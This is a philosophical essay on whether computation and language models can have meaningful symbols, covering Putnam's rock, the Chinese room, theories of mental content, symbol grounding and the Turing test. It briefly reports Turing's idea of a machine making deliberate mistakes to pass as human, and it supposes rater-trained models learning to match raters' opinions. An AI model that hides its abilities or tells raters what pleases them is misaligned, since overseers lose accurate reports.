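2. Let s₁ be the collection of all the complete states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the collection for the second minute, and so on up to s₆. None of these collections overlap.
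3. Define Red as "s₁ or s₄", Green as "s₂ or s₅" and Amber as "s₃ or s₆".
4. The rock then goes through the controller's states in the right order.
5. Given the influences from outside, the laws of nature ensured that each state led to the next, so the rock's being in Red caused it to go into Green.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ |
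| State of the controller | Red | Green | Amber | Red | Green | Amber |

The same method works for any open system and any automaton that receives no input. Putnam accepted that people cannot assign inputs and outputs as freely as inner states, since a rock, for example, produces no typed output. For automata with inputs and outputs, he claimed only that any system with the right outward behaviour realises the automaton. Even this weaker claim, if true, would reduce functionalism to behaviourism, because the two-state and three-state Coke machines would have each other's inner states.

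### Why the rock is not a traffic light

Chalmers objected that the rock only happened to go through the right sequence. To implement the automaton, a system must go into a state that counts as Green *whenever* it is in one that counts as Red. If a passing lorry had shaken the rock at 12:01, the rock might have entered a state that is not on Putnam's list. The automaton's unused rules matter too. A controller might have a fourth state for emergencies that never came up that morning, and Putnam's method doesn't cover what the rock would have done in it. Chalmers did not rely on the objection that "s₁ or s₄" is an artificial jumble and not a real state, because he knew of no objective way to separate natural states from unnatural ones.

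Chalmers then found that these objections could easily be met. A rock implements every automaton without inputs if it contains something that reliably goes through a series of states, like a clock, and something that stays in whatever position it is put, like a dial. He concluded that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, since each can only follow a fixed sequence of states.

Suppose the controller also has a button, that the light doesn't change while somebody presses it, and that tapping the rock counts as pressing the button. Nobody did either that morning. If somebody had pressed the button throughout the second minute, the controller would have stayed at Green, but a rock with a clock inside would have moved on to s₃, and so to Amber, even if somebody had tapped it. This rock therefore does not implement the controller with a button, even though its actual history fits.

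There is a way round this as well. Suppose the rock gains a long scratch for each minute in which somebody taps it and a short one for each minute in which nobody does. We can then label every possible sequence of scratches with the state that the controller would have reached after the same inputs. Under this labelling, the rock would have reached the right state whatever the inputs had been. By the same trick, the two-state Coke machine would implement the three-state one if it also recorded the coins it received. Chalmers found this very counterintuitive, and it shows that the right counterfactual behaviour is not enough for implementation.

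He therefore proposed automata whose states have parts. One example is a controller with three switches, one for each colour. At each step, unless somebody is pressing the button, the green switch takes the red switch's previous setting, amber takes green's and red takes amber's. To implement this automaton, a system needs a separate physical region for each switch. It must also respond correctly to every combination of settings, including those that do not normally occur, such as red and green both on.

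The scratched rock has only one list, so it fails. Giving each of three regions its own copy of the list doesn't help, because the regions still don't affect one another as the switches do. Suppose that only red is on, and somebody replaces the green region's list with one that counts as "on". Amber should come on at the next step, but the amber region adds a scratch to its own list, as it would have done anyway, and amber stays off.

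Chalmers found one kind of false implementation that still meets his conditions. If every region copied the lists of all three regions at every step, someone could work out a suitable set of names. The lists would triple in length each time, though, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. Chalmers thought such a system should not count, but he could not say exactly which condition would exclude it. He also suspected that requiring separate regions was too strict, since ordinary computers move data around in memory. His definition is unfinished, but it excludes rocks and walls, because nothing in a wall corresponds to the way pressing a different key in WordStar puts a different letter on the screen.

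Searle anticipated this reply in his address. He allowed that a stricter definition of computation, one that mentions causal relations between states, might exclude the wall, but he insisted that syntax would still depend on an observer. Chalmers accepted this only in the weak sense that a system usually implements several automata, and people choose which of them to talk about. Chalmers seems right, because his definition doesn't mention a user or an interpreter, so whether a machine meets it doesn't depend on anybody's opinion. If Searle wanted to reserve the word "computer" for things that people use to represent something, functionalists could agree and state their view in terms of causal organisation instead.

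In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) questioned whether things that never happen could matter to experience. Over a limited time and with known inputs, any open system can still match the steps that a program actually goes through. Bishop argued that if going through those steps produces experience in a robot, it should also do so in a rock. Chalmers mentions a related argument by Maudlin, who asked whether blocking an unused connection could remove an experience. These arguments are a serious problem for the view that computation produces consciousness, since a person's experience at noon does not seem to depend on what would have happened if the phone had rung. They are much less of a problem for a theory of understanding, because someone who understands a question would have answered a different question differently, unlike a recording that happens to play the right answer.

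### Fodor's claim that the operator runs nothing

If implementation is as demanding as Chalmers thought, the operator in the Chinese room may not meet the conditions. Fodor argued that the operator does not, in an exchange with Searle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates to 1991. A symbol in a computer directly causes what happens next, whereas in the room a person reads the symbol, looks up a rule and acts on it. Fodor argued that this intervening person prevents the room from implementing the program that a Chinese speaker's brain implements. If he was right, we can't conclude anything about systems that do implement that program from the operator's failure to understand.

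Searle called Fodor's objection perhaps the most desperate of all the criticisms he had received. He said it implied that the man fails to carry out the steps of the program precisely because he sets out to do so, and that Fodor had given no argument for this. Searle had the stronger case here, because a definition of running a program that excludes the operator also excludes Turing's paper machine, one of the original examples. Chalmers, who rejected Searle's conclusion, also thought that the room implements the program. If one of the marks on the paper had been different, the later marks would have been too, and it does not matter that a person makes the changes.

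But this reply is hard to reconcile with Searle's argument about the wall. If running a program is only a matter of interpretation, it is no more a fact that the operator runs the Chinese program than that the wall runs WordStar. The room is a counterexample to strong AI only if the operator really runs the program.

### Mapmakers and transistors

Searle's argument of 1990 has had a revival in the debate about conscious AI. Its best-known new version is by Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind. PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) reports that his paper had over 28,000 downloads within six weeks, and that he was not speaking for his employer. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues roughly as follows:

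1. Physical quantities such as voltage vary continuously, while computation needs a finite set of symbols.
2. So somebody must decide which voltages count as the same symbol.
3. Only a conscious agent, whom Lerchner calls a mapmaker, can do that.
4. So computation presupposes consciousness and cannot produce it.

Lerchner's main example is a device that steps through a series of voltages. One person could interpret the series as a melody, another as the same melody backwards and a third as stock prices, and nothing in the voltages makes one interpretation more correct than the others. Lerchner accepts that circuits settle into stable states on their own, but holds that these states are not symbols until a mapmaker assigns them to an alphabet.

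In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Shuqin Ma and Ryota Kanai agree that such labels depend on an observer, but reply that the organisation of a circuit does not. Calling a high voltage "1" is a convention, but whether that voltage opens the next gate depends on the device. They distinguish labels from claims about organisation by whether they can be wrong. A claim about how a circuit is organised predicts what will happen if somebody changes one of its voltages, and that prediction can fail, whereas a label can only differ from someone else's. Scientists still have to choose where a system begins and ends and which variables to measure, but experiments can show that they chose badly.

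This is a good answer to the melody example, which has the same weakness as Putnam's rock. A single series of voltages fits many descriptions, but far fewer of them also fit what the device would have done in other circumstances. Lerchner says that a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts makes no difference to the computation because a mapmaker has decided to treat the two alike. But the next transistor may respond to both in the same way, whether or not anyone is looking. The fact that people designed it to do this doesn't imply that it needs a conscious mind to keep working.

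Bishop and S. J. Nasuto defended Lerchner in November 2026. They argue that if two different machines can share an organisation, it must be an abstract type, and that somebody still has to decide which physical systems belong to that type. This confuses classifying things with making them alike. Two keys with the same pattern of notches open the same lock even if nobody has ever compared them. Bishop and Nasuto are more convincing when they say that an accurate computational description of a mechanism does not show that the mechanism is conscious. Ma and Kanai agree, since they present their criteria as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness.

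The same applies to a chip running a language model. Anyone could label a record of its voltages as stock prices. But if a user changes one word of a question, the voltages change in ways that depend on the network's connection strengths, and often the answer changes too. Someone could predict these changes from knowledge of the network, but not from the list of stock prices alone. This is good evidence that the chip really is running the network, though it does not settle whether the chip's symbols mean anything to the system that uses them.

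## How symbols could come to mean something

People usually learn what a hamburger is by seeing, making or eating one, or by hearing about hamburgers from somebody who has. The computer in Searle's argument has no such contact with hamburgers. Supporters of the robot reply, which Searle associated with Yale, therefore imagine a computer that controls a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that the robot can walk about, hammer nails and eat. They argue that the computer's symbols would then have causal links to hamburgers, and that the computer would understand what the symbols mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Boden, Dennett, Fodor and Harnad among those who have endorsed some version of this reply.

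### The operator inside the robot

Searle pointed out that anyone who asks for cameras and limbs has conceded that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. He also thought adding them would not help. He imagined the operator working inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters that reach the operator now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors in the robot's legs. The operator does not know this, so to him they are just more characters to deal with. He still understands no Chinese, and Searle concluded that the robot has no thoughts about anything.

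Here too Searle treats the operator's ignorance as evidence about the whole system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asking the robot in Chinese what it sees. The robot might answer "an old friend", while the operator, if we telephoned him, would complain that he sees only the same four walls. Nobody would hold the operator guilty if the robot destroyed parts of Tokyo.

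Dennett asked what would happen if the robot were the operator's own body. Searle answered that it would depend on the instructions. If one instruction tells the operator to pass the salt whenever somebody holds up a certain character, he will soon guess what the character means. But then he is learning Chinese in the ordinary way, by attaching a meaning to a symbol himself. This seems right, so the example shows only how somebody who already has thoughts about salt could learn a word for it, not how a system could come to have such thoughts.

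In *Searle on what only brains can do*, a commentary published with Searle's paper in 1980, Fodor objected to the form of Searle's argument. He agreed that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs. But he thought that the right causal connections with the world could supply what was missing, and that a connection through a man in the robot's head was not of the right kind. In his view, Searle had found one peculiar link that fails and wrongly inferred that every link would fail.

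Searle replied that no causal connection between the Chinese character for egg foo yung and the dish would be enough to give the character meaning. If the operator is unaware of the connection, the character still means nothing to him. If he is aware of it, his awareness is already a thought about egg foo yung, so symbols and causes have not produced the meaning by themselves. This reply is weak because it assumes that somebody inside the system has to know about the connection. A diner can think about egg foo yung without knowing how the activity of her neurons is connected with the dish.

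Searle and Putnam also disagreed about where meaning comes from. Searle held that what happens in the brain is enough to give a thought its content, since a person who hallucinates a tree can have exactly the same experience as someone who sees one. Putnam had come to think that it was not enough. He argued in 1981 that a brain kept in a vat since birth, with a computer feeding it an imaginary world, could not wonder whether it was in a vat, because nothing would connect its word "vat" with vats. Many philosophers of the 1980s sided with Putnam. But Fodor had admitted that he could not say which causal connections give a symbol its meaning, and the question proved surprisingly hard to answer.

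### A horse at dusk

On the simplest causal theory, a symbol means whatever causes it. Suppose that Anna has a mental symbol, COW, that occurs when she sees a cow. One misty evening she mistakes a horse for a cow, so the horse causes COW. On this theory, COW then means "cow or horse at dusk", and Anna's thought is true. The same reasoning would make every mistaken thought true. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a statement with "or" in it. Newell and Simon's definition of designation has the same difficulty, since Anna's behaviour that evening depends on the horse.

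The American philosopher Fred Dretske began with information. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he proposed that a signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r) = 1,

given what the receiver already knows, and when that knowledge alone would leave the matter open. Information in this sense is never false. If horses sometimes cause COW, then COW does not carry the information that a cow is there, and Dretske needed some other way to explain how Anna could be wrong. He appealed to the period in which she learned the concept. While her parents were correcting her, COW came to respond only to cows, and what it indicated then fixed what it means now. Fodor objected that a horse at dusk would have fooled her during those lessons too, if one had happened to walk by. So even then COW indicated only "cow or horse at dusk".

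Dretske's later theory, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), explains what a state means by the function it acquires through learning. Suppose Anna grew up on a farm and learned to open a gate whenever COW occurred, because COW indicated a cow and her parents praised her for letting cows in. Learning gave COW control of her arm *because* of what it indicated, and it now has the function of indicating cows. A fuel gauge that sticks at "full" still has the function of showing how much fuel there is. Similarly, COW still has the function of indicating cows when a horse sets it off, but fails to perform it.

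Ruth Millikan also relied on functions in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), but she focused more on how an organism uses a state than on what causes it. A frog, for example, snaps at small dark things that move past it. These are usually flies, but it will also snap at lead pellets that an experimenter rolls by. On Millikan's theory, the meaning of the frog's visual state depends on what had to be true when snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive. There had to be food in front of them, so the state means, roughly, "food there", and it is false when a pellet causes it.

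On this theory, what a state means does not depend on how often it is right. Millikan's example was the beaver, which slaps its tail on the water to signal danger. Even if most slaps were false alarms, the signal would still mean danger, because the few correct ones explain why beavers go on slapping and diving. Not every concept needs its own evolutionary history, either. Evolution gave people mechanisms for learning, and Millikan argued that the states these mechanisms produce get their functions from the mechanisms.

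Fodor thought that natural selection was too coarse to determine a meaning. In the frog's pond, nearly every small dark moving thing is a fly and every fly is food, so selection would have favoured the same frogs whether their state meant "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". Millikan could answer that only the food explains why snapping kept frogs alive, since being small and dark does not make something nourishing. That is a good answer for frogs, but it is less clear that it would separate "cow" from "dairy animal" in Anna's case. Searle rejected the whole approach because he thought functions exist only relative to an observer. But whether some frogs left more offspring because they caught flies is a fact about the past that does not depend on any observer.

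Fodor's own theory, which he published in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and revised in 1990, uses neither history nor purpose. COW means cow, he proposed, if it meets these conditions:

1. Cows cause COW.
2. Some other things, such as horses at dusk, cause COW as well.
3. The link between horses and COW depends on the link between cows and COW, but not the other way round.

Horses cause COW in Anna only because she takes them for cows. If cows didn't tend to cause COW in her, horses wouldn't either. But if better glasses stopped her confusing the two, cows would still cause COW. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence, and it explains why COW is a mistake when a horse causes it but not when a cow does.

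The theory gives a different result for the frog. Flies and pellets both have the look that the frog's eyes respond to, so nothing suggests that pellets cause its state only because flies do. Fodor accepted that the state means something like "small dark moving thing" and that a frog snapping at a pellet is not misrepresenting the pellet. A more serious problem is explaining why the dependence holds in Anna. The natural explanation is that she uses COW to think about cows, but Fodor could not say that without assuming what he had set out to explain. He answered that meeting his condition was enough for a symbol to have meaning, whatever made the condition hold. This avoids the circularity but leaves it unclear how anyone could establish that a new kind of system meets the condition.

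None of these accounts won general agreement, but they show that a causal theory can allow for error, which the simplest version cannot. They therefore gave Fodor's reply to Searle some theoretical support.

### Meaning from other symbols

A rival group of philosophers, including Gilbert Harman and Ned Block, looked for meaning in the relations between symbols. Their view, conceptual role semantics, works best for logical words. A person means *and* by a symbol if she is willing to infer "A and B" from "A" and "B", and to infer either part from "A and B". There is no object called *and* for the symbol to be connected with. On this view, COW likewise gets its meaning from the inferences Anna draws with it, for example that the thing in the field is an animal, eats grass and could give milk.

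The role of COW helps to explain how Anna discovers her mistake, because she expects a moo and hears a neigh. But her thought is false only if COW applies to cows and not to horses, and its role, a pattern of inferences, does not by itself determine what it applies to. Putnam's Twin Earth raises the same problem, since the word "water" has the same role there as on Earth but refers to a different liquid.

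Block responded in 1986 by dividing meaning into two parts, a role in the head and a relation between the symbol and the world. Harman preferred to extend the role beyond the head to include seeing cows and milking them. Both proposals meet the objection, but only by bringing back the causal connections that a pure role theory was supposed to do without. Putnam's difficulty about children and zoologists also returns, since no two people draw exactly the same inferences about cows.

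### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad gave the objection its best-known form in 1990. He imagined having to learn Chinese as a second language with only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Looking up one string of characters would only lead you to more strings, and you would never find out what any of them meant. This would be very difficult, although people who decipher ancient scripts do something like it, because they already know a language and know what the world is like. Harnad thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese as a *first* language from the same dictionary, and that a purely symbolic model of the mind faces the same task. The symbol grounding problem, as he called it, is how a system's symbols can have meanings of their own, and not just the meanings that people give them when they read them.

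Some supporters of symbolic AI thought that a symbol-processing module could do the thinking, and that engineers would only need to plug in cameras and motors. Harnad thought this badly underestimated the work of picking out the things that symbols refer to. He proposed building upwards from the senses, with two kinds of representation beneath the symbols:

- **Iconic representations** are copies of what reaches the senses, such as the shapes that a horse casts on the retina. By comparing them, a person can tell two horses apart or judge how similar they are.
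- **Categorical representations** keep only the features that reliably separate members of a category from everything it might be confused with. They allow a person to identify something as a horse and not a donkey.

The word "horse" is then a name for whatever the categorical representation picks out. Once a system has some such names, it can combine them. Harnad's example was "zebra", which he defined as "horse" and "stripes". Someone who had learned to recognise horses and stripes could identify a zebra at first sight, because the new word inherits its grounding from the other two. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn the features.

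He also thought that the Chinese room argument would not work against a robot built this way. The operator can carry out any computation, but turning light into an image is a physical process, not a computation. An operator who receives characters from the robot's camera therefore does only part of what the robot does. In *The Failures of Computationalism*, Searle (1993) wrote that he and Harnad agreed on little except that the room had dealt strong AI a knockout blow.

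Harnad's proposal describes in useful detail how a word could be connected with horses. But he accepted that an icon no more means a horse than a photograph does, and sorting things reliably does not explain meaning by itself. If a network always classifies horses at dusk as cows, it might have the category of cows and be making errors, or it might have a category that includes both cows and horses at dusk and be making none. Harnad answered that feedback corrects the network whenever a confusion matters. His account is therefore similar to Dretske's, and it also has to appeal to functions or something like them.

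### The octopus on the cable

The dictionary example became relevant to language models in 2020, when the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller told a story about an octopus. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable on the seabed. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. After a while it can predict how one islander will answer the other, so it cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place.

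The octopus does well with small talk. When the remaining islander describes a catapult for throwing coconuts, it replies with the kind of praise that has followed similar messages before. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't offer anything useful, because it does not know what bears and sticks are. Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argued that a system given only the expressions cannot learn that relation.

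The story makes one claim about what the octopus can do and another about whether doing it would be enough for understanding. The first claim, that the octopus could not give useful advice about a bear, has failed as a forecast about language models, since current models readily give such advice. The octopus had read only two people's messages, whereas language models have read survival manuals. But Bender and Koller also held that when the octopus's replies happen to make sense, the islander supplies all the meaning, and better advice does not answer that claim. According to *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026), the most widely accepted view is still that models trained only on text fail Harnad's test.

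In 2021 William Merrill and colleagues studied a mathematical version of the dispute. They asked whether a learner could work out which expressions have the same meaning by seeing only text in which speakers made true assertions. They proved that it could if every expression means the same thing in every context, but that the task can be impossible to compute if meanings vary with context, as they do in English. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites this as the formal version of Bender and Koller's claim. The proof concerns guaranteed success in the worst case, so it does not show that a model must fail on ordinary English. Even a successful learner would know only that two expressions have the same meaning, not what either is about.

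### Does text reach the world?

One reply is that text is more closely connected to the world than the story suggests. People write that cows eat grass because cows do eat grass. A causal chain runs from cows to writers, then to their texts, and then to a model's connection strengths. People rely on similar chains. Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other speakers could tell the difference. Van Duijn and colleagues include this kind of reference through a community among the replies to sceptics.

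*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes more modestly from the same facts that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it. The texts they are trained on already have meaning because people have connected the words with things by perceiving them, handling them and holding one another responsible for what they say. The models can only weaken this grounding, as they do when they invent facts. The comparison with Putnam's elms needs more than a causal chain, because a photocopier can also be at the end of a chain that begins with cows, and it refers to nothing. Putnam, unlike the photocopier, used the word "elm" to make claims and accepted correction from people who knew more.

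Training may supply part of what the photocopier lacks. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a language model's internal states can refer to things in the world without a body or senses. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), they describe recasting Harnad's question as the *vector grounding problem*, because language models compute with lists of numbers, or vectors, rather than the symbols of older programs. They distinguish reference from other things called grounding, such as links to perception and movement, links between words, agreement between speakers and links to a store of facts. Their argument for reference resembles Dretske's and Millikan's. Once a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by rewarding good answers. If a state survives this training because it helped the model get facts about cows right, it has the function of matching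 those facts.

This seems the most promising of the replies, but it depends on what the training rewards. Suppose that people rate the answers and prefer those they already believe. Then the state may have survived because it pleased the raters, and its function may be to match their opinions. This is the frog's problem again, with opinions in place of small dark things and facts in place of food. Matching opinions differs from matching facts when a rater is wrong. Developers can also separate the two by checking answers against something other than opinion, for instance by running a program that the model has written.

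Many current models also take images or act through tools, so they no longer resemble the octopus. Searle would have said that a picture reaches the model as more numbers. That is true, but numbers from a camera vary with what is in front of the camera, and the causal theories require nothing more exotic than that. The theories of the 1980s divide over these systems as follows:

| Theory | Could a text-only model's symbol for cows mean *cow*? | What images or tools would add |
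|---|---|---|
| Information (Dretske, 1981) | Doubtful; it indicates that people have written about cows, not that a cow is present | It could indicate a cow in a picture, if it does so reliably |
| Function (Dretske, 1988; Millikan) | Yes, if training favoured the symbol because it matched facts about cows; no, if it only helped to predict text | Training could reward a match with the picture or the success of an action |
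| Asymmetric dependence (Fodor) | Unclear, because the link from cows runs through other people's minds | A link that does not run through writers |
| Role among symbols (Harman, Block) | Largely yes, if the model draws the inferences people draw; for Block, this covers only one part of meaning | The role would include perception and action |
| Symbol grounding (Harnad) | No; the model has only the dictionary | Yes, if it learns features that pick out cows and builds other meanings on them |

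Fodor's case is awkward because in 1980 he refused to count a connection through the man in the robot's head. But that man does not know that his characters have anything to do with cows, whereas the writers used the word "cow" because they were thinking about cows.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports new support for the role theory from Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill. They hold that a system's internal states get their meaning from their relations to one another, and that a language model can therefore learn an important part of what words mean from text alone. Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy reply that models which learn from how words occur together come close to human judgements of which words are similar, but miss the perceptions, goals and beliefs that go with the words. Ellie Pavlick thinks it is premature to object that models lack symbols or grounding until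 researchers have worked out what the models' representations are like.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) have begun to do this in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*. They tested whether a model uses information about the surroundings when it predicts a word, and traced where in the network this happens. The models learned to connect words to the surroundings without being trained specifically to do so. The connection formed mainly in the middle layers, where parts of the network called attention heads gather this information and use it to predict the word. Wu and colleagues found the same mechanism in conversations that included images. It appeared in transformers, the design behind most language models, and in state-space models, a newer design, but not in one-directional LSTMs, an older one.

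This is evidence against the idea that a language model can only connect words with other words. The failure of the older networks also suggests that not every text predictor makes this connection. But the experiments concern a link between two things inside the model, a word and a representation of the surroundings. Dretske, Millikan and Fodor were trying to answer a further question, whether such a representation is itself about the surroundings. When the input comes from a camera, the model has both a causal link to the surroundings and a mechanism that uses it to choose the right word, which is close to what Harnad asked for. When the model gets only a written description, its link to the surroundings still depends on whoever wrote it.

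Tools can shorten the chain in the other direction. If a model sends a command to switch on a heater, reads the thermometer and tries again when the room is still cold, it has a symbol that designates the heater in Newell and Simon's sense. If developers also reward the model for warming the room, Dretske and Millikan would have a reason to say that the symbol's function concerns the heater itself, regardless of what people have written about heaters.

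## Behaviour as evidence of understanding

People judge understanding mainly by what others say and do. They don't use a theory of what gives symbols their meaning to decide whether a friend has understood a joke, and such theories are hard to apply to a particular machine. Turing proposed judging machines much as we judge people, thirty years before Searle published the Chinese room argument.

### Turing's imitation game

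Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a game for three people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He proposed this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. In the version that became standard, a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

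Typing hides the machine's body and voice but lets the interrogator raise almost any subject. In Turing's sample dialogue, the witness declines to write a sonnet, solves a chess problem, and takes half a minute to add two five-digit numbers, getting the answer wrong by 100. Turing explained later in the paper that a machine would make deliberate mistakes because perfect arithmetic would give it away. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes.

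Readers have taken the proposal in two ways. On the evidential reading, good conversation is evidence that a machine is intelligent, but a later discovery about its inner workings could show that it is not. On the behaviourist reading, intelligence is simply the ability to converse this well, so no discovery about the machine's inner workings could show that it lacks intelligence.

Turing's paper gives some support both to the view that the game provides evidence of thinking and to the view that it replaces the question about thinking. He treated it as a way of gathering evidence when he compared it to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". His imaginary examiner asks why a sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day, and whether Mr Pickwick would mind the comparison. But Turing also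 wanted to replace the question about thinking, which suggests that he saw nothing beyond success in the game for it to be evidence of. In a discussion in 1952 he said that asking whether a machine could pass his test was not the same as asking whether it could think, but seemed near enough for his purposes. He never claimed that a thinking machine must pass, since it might think in a way quite unlike ours and do badly at imitating us.

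### The other-minds reply

Turing expected critics to object that a machine could pass his test without feeling anything. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing answered that, taken to the extreme, this view would mean that nobody could be sure another person thinks without being that person. He wrote that people avoid arguing endlessly about this by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

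Searle met a similar argument at Yale and called it the other-minds reply:

1. We know that other people understand Chinese only from their behaviour.
2. A computer could in principle behave just as well.
3. So if we attribute understanding to other people, we must attribute it to such a computer too.

Searle thought this missed the point. He was asking what he attributes to other people when he says that they understand things, not how he knows that they do. He argued that it could not be just a program with the right output, because the Chinese room has both without understanding. If he was right about the room, this is a good answer to the behaviourist reading. It is a much weaker answer to the evidential reading, because someone can agree that understanding is more than behaviour and still ask why the same behaviour should be good evidence of it in people and worthless in machines.

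Searle argued that we credit dogs and monkeys with mental states partly because we cannot otherwise make sense of what they do, and partly because their eyes, noses and skin are made of similar stuff to ours. This undermines the premise that we have only behaviour to go on with other people. Searle agreed that we would find it irresistible to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, but he thought we should stop doing so on learning that a formal program accounted for everything it did.

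But a complete explanation of one kind need not rule out another. A neuroscientist might someday explain everything a person says in terms of nerve cells, and nobody would conclude that the person had understood nothing. Finding a program inside the robot should change our minds only if we already have a reason to think that programs do not produce understanding. Searle believed that his Chinese room argument provided that reason, so his answer depends on whether the argument succeeds.

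### A machine that looks up every reply

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), attacked the behaviourist reading without relying on the Chinese room. He first made that reading as strong as he could. Some human judges are too easily fooled; Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private. Others might reject an intelligent machine because its style seemed mechanical. Block therefore removed the judge and supposed, for the sake of argument, that somebody could define a "sensible" reply. He also required only the capacity to reply sensibly, not the tendency, because an intelligent being might be paralysed or have a reason to act stupid. On the improved definition, a system has conversational intelligence if it can reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

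This version avoids the usual objections to behaviourism. A perfect actor could fake pain, but it is hard to see how anything could fake intelligence perfectly without being intelligent.

Block then described something that could. English has a finite number of words, and people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers lists every one in which one party's contributions are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might decide what Block's Aunt Bertha would say if her nephew sat her down at a teletype. The machine then works as follows:

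1. The interrogator types a sentence, such as "Did you sleep well?"
2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence, perhaps a complaint about noisy neighbours.
3. The interrogator asks whether Bertha spoke to them about it.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with exactly these three sentences, picks one and types its fourth sentence.
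5. It continues in the same way until the hour is up.

This machine meets the definition, yet Block said it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun and stored it in exactly that place. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism.

Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how it is produced, but he distinguished this from the claim that only human processing counts. Martians who reasoned by different methods could be as intelligent as we are. His imagined machine shows only that at least one kind of processing, simple search through an enormous memory, does not amount to intelligence however good the results, and functionalists can agree with that.

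### Ten to the power of four hundred

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Choi's figure for strings of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 shows why, since each word multiplies the number of possible strings by 10,000:

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if every atom could store one whole string, the list would need 10³²⁰ such universes. Most of the strings are nonsense, but leaving those out still leaves too many to store. Block assumed 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and about 100 sentences in an hour, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He also described a smaller version that stores a branching tree, with a single reply to each thing the interrogator might say. If half the sentences are the interrogator's, the tree still has about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

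Block answered that the machine only has to be logically possible. Behaviourists claim to define intelligence, and their definition fails if something unintelligent could meet it, just as a definition of life fails if paper clips would meet it. He added that the obstacle to building the machine comes from physics, which limits how much information fits into a space, and not from psychology. If matter were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit into a space the size of a head.

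This seems right as an answer to the behaviourist reading, but it doesn't refute the evidential reading. Evidence only has to distinguish between things that could actually exist, and a table of whole conversations would be too large to exist in our universe. This makes conversation better evidence of intelligence, because anything that can talk sensibly for an hour about whatever comes up must be doing something cleverer than looking up its replies in such a table, though how much cleverer remains open.

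Block discussed several other objections, including that his argument would rule out intelligence in every computer, since people program them all. He replied that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as people do even though they owe much of theirs to their parents. He thought the machine in his own example lacked intelligence because its processing was too elementary, not because its lines came from somebody else. In a note, he said it would be no more intelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. He admitted that he could not say exactly what richer processing would involve.

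Another critic might propose a test with no fixed length, which the table would eventually fail because it must end somewhere. But no person could pass a test lasting five hundred years either. A behaviourist could reply that people would go on for ever if they had unlimited memory and patience, but this reply refers to memory and motivation, which are facts about what goes on inside them.

In 1978, Dennett responded to an early version of Block's paper by proposing that a system is intelligent only if it produces its sensible replies without an explosive growth in search. Newell and Simon had said that the task of intelligence was to avoid such an explosion. Block thought Dennett had conceded his point, because the new condition concerns internal processing rather than behaviour. He also found the condition unclear. If it requires systems to avoid the explosion altogether, people might fail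 it, since human thought may only postpone the explosion for long enough to be useful. If postponing it is enough, a smaller machine of the same kind as Block's might qualify.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, subtitled *Why Block's argument against behaviorism is unsound*, replies more directly that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processing, accounts for its lack of intelligence. This reply has to identify a fault in the machine's conversations, which Block stipulated to be sensible whatever the interrogator types. One candidate is that the machine cannot discuss the latest news. Block answered that the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who had heard nothing for twenty-five years. Ignorance of the news is not stupidity, so a behaviourist would need to find a failing that no intelligent person could share.

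### The intentional stance

Dennett thought that belief was closely tied to predictable behaviour, but in a different way from the behaviourists. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do. A chess computer illustrates all three:

- **The physical stance.** A physicist could in principle predict the computer's next move from the state of its circuits and the laws of physics. For an opponent at the board, this is hopeless.
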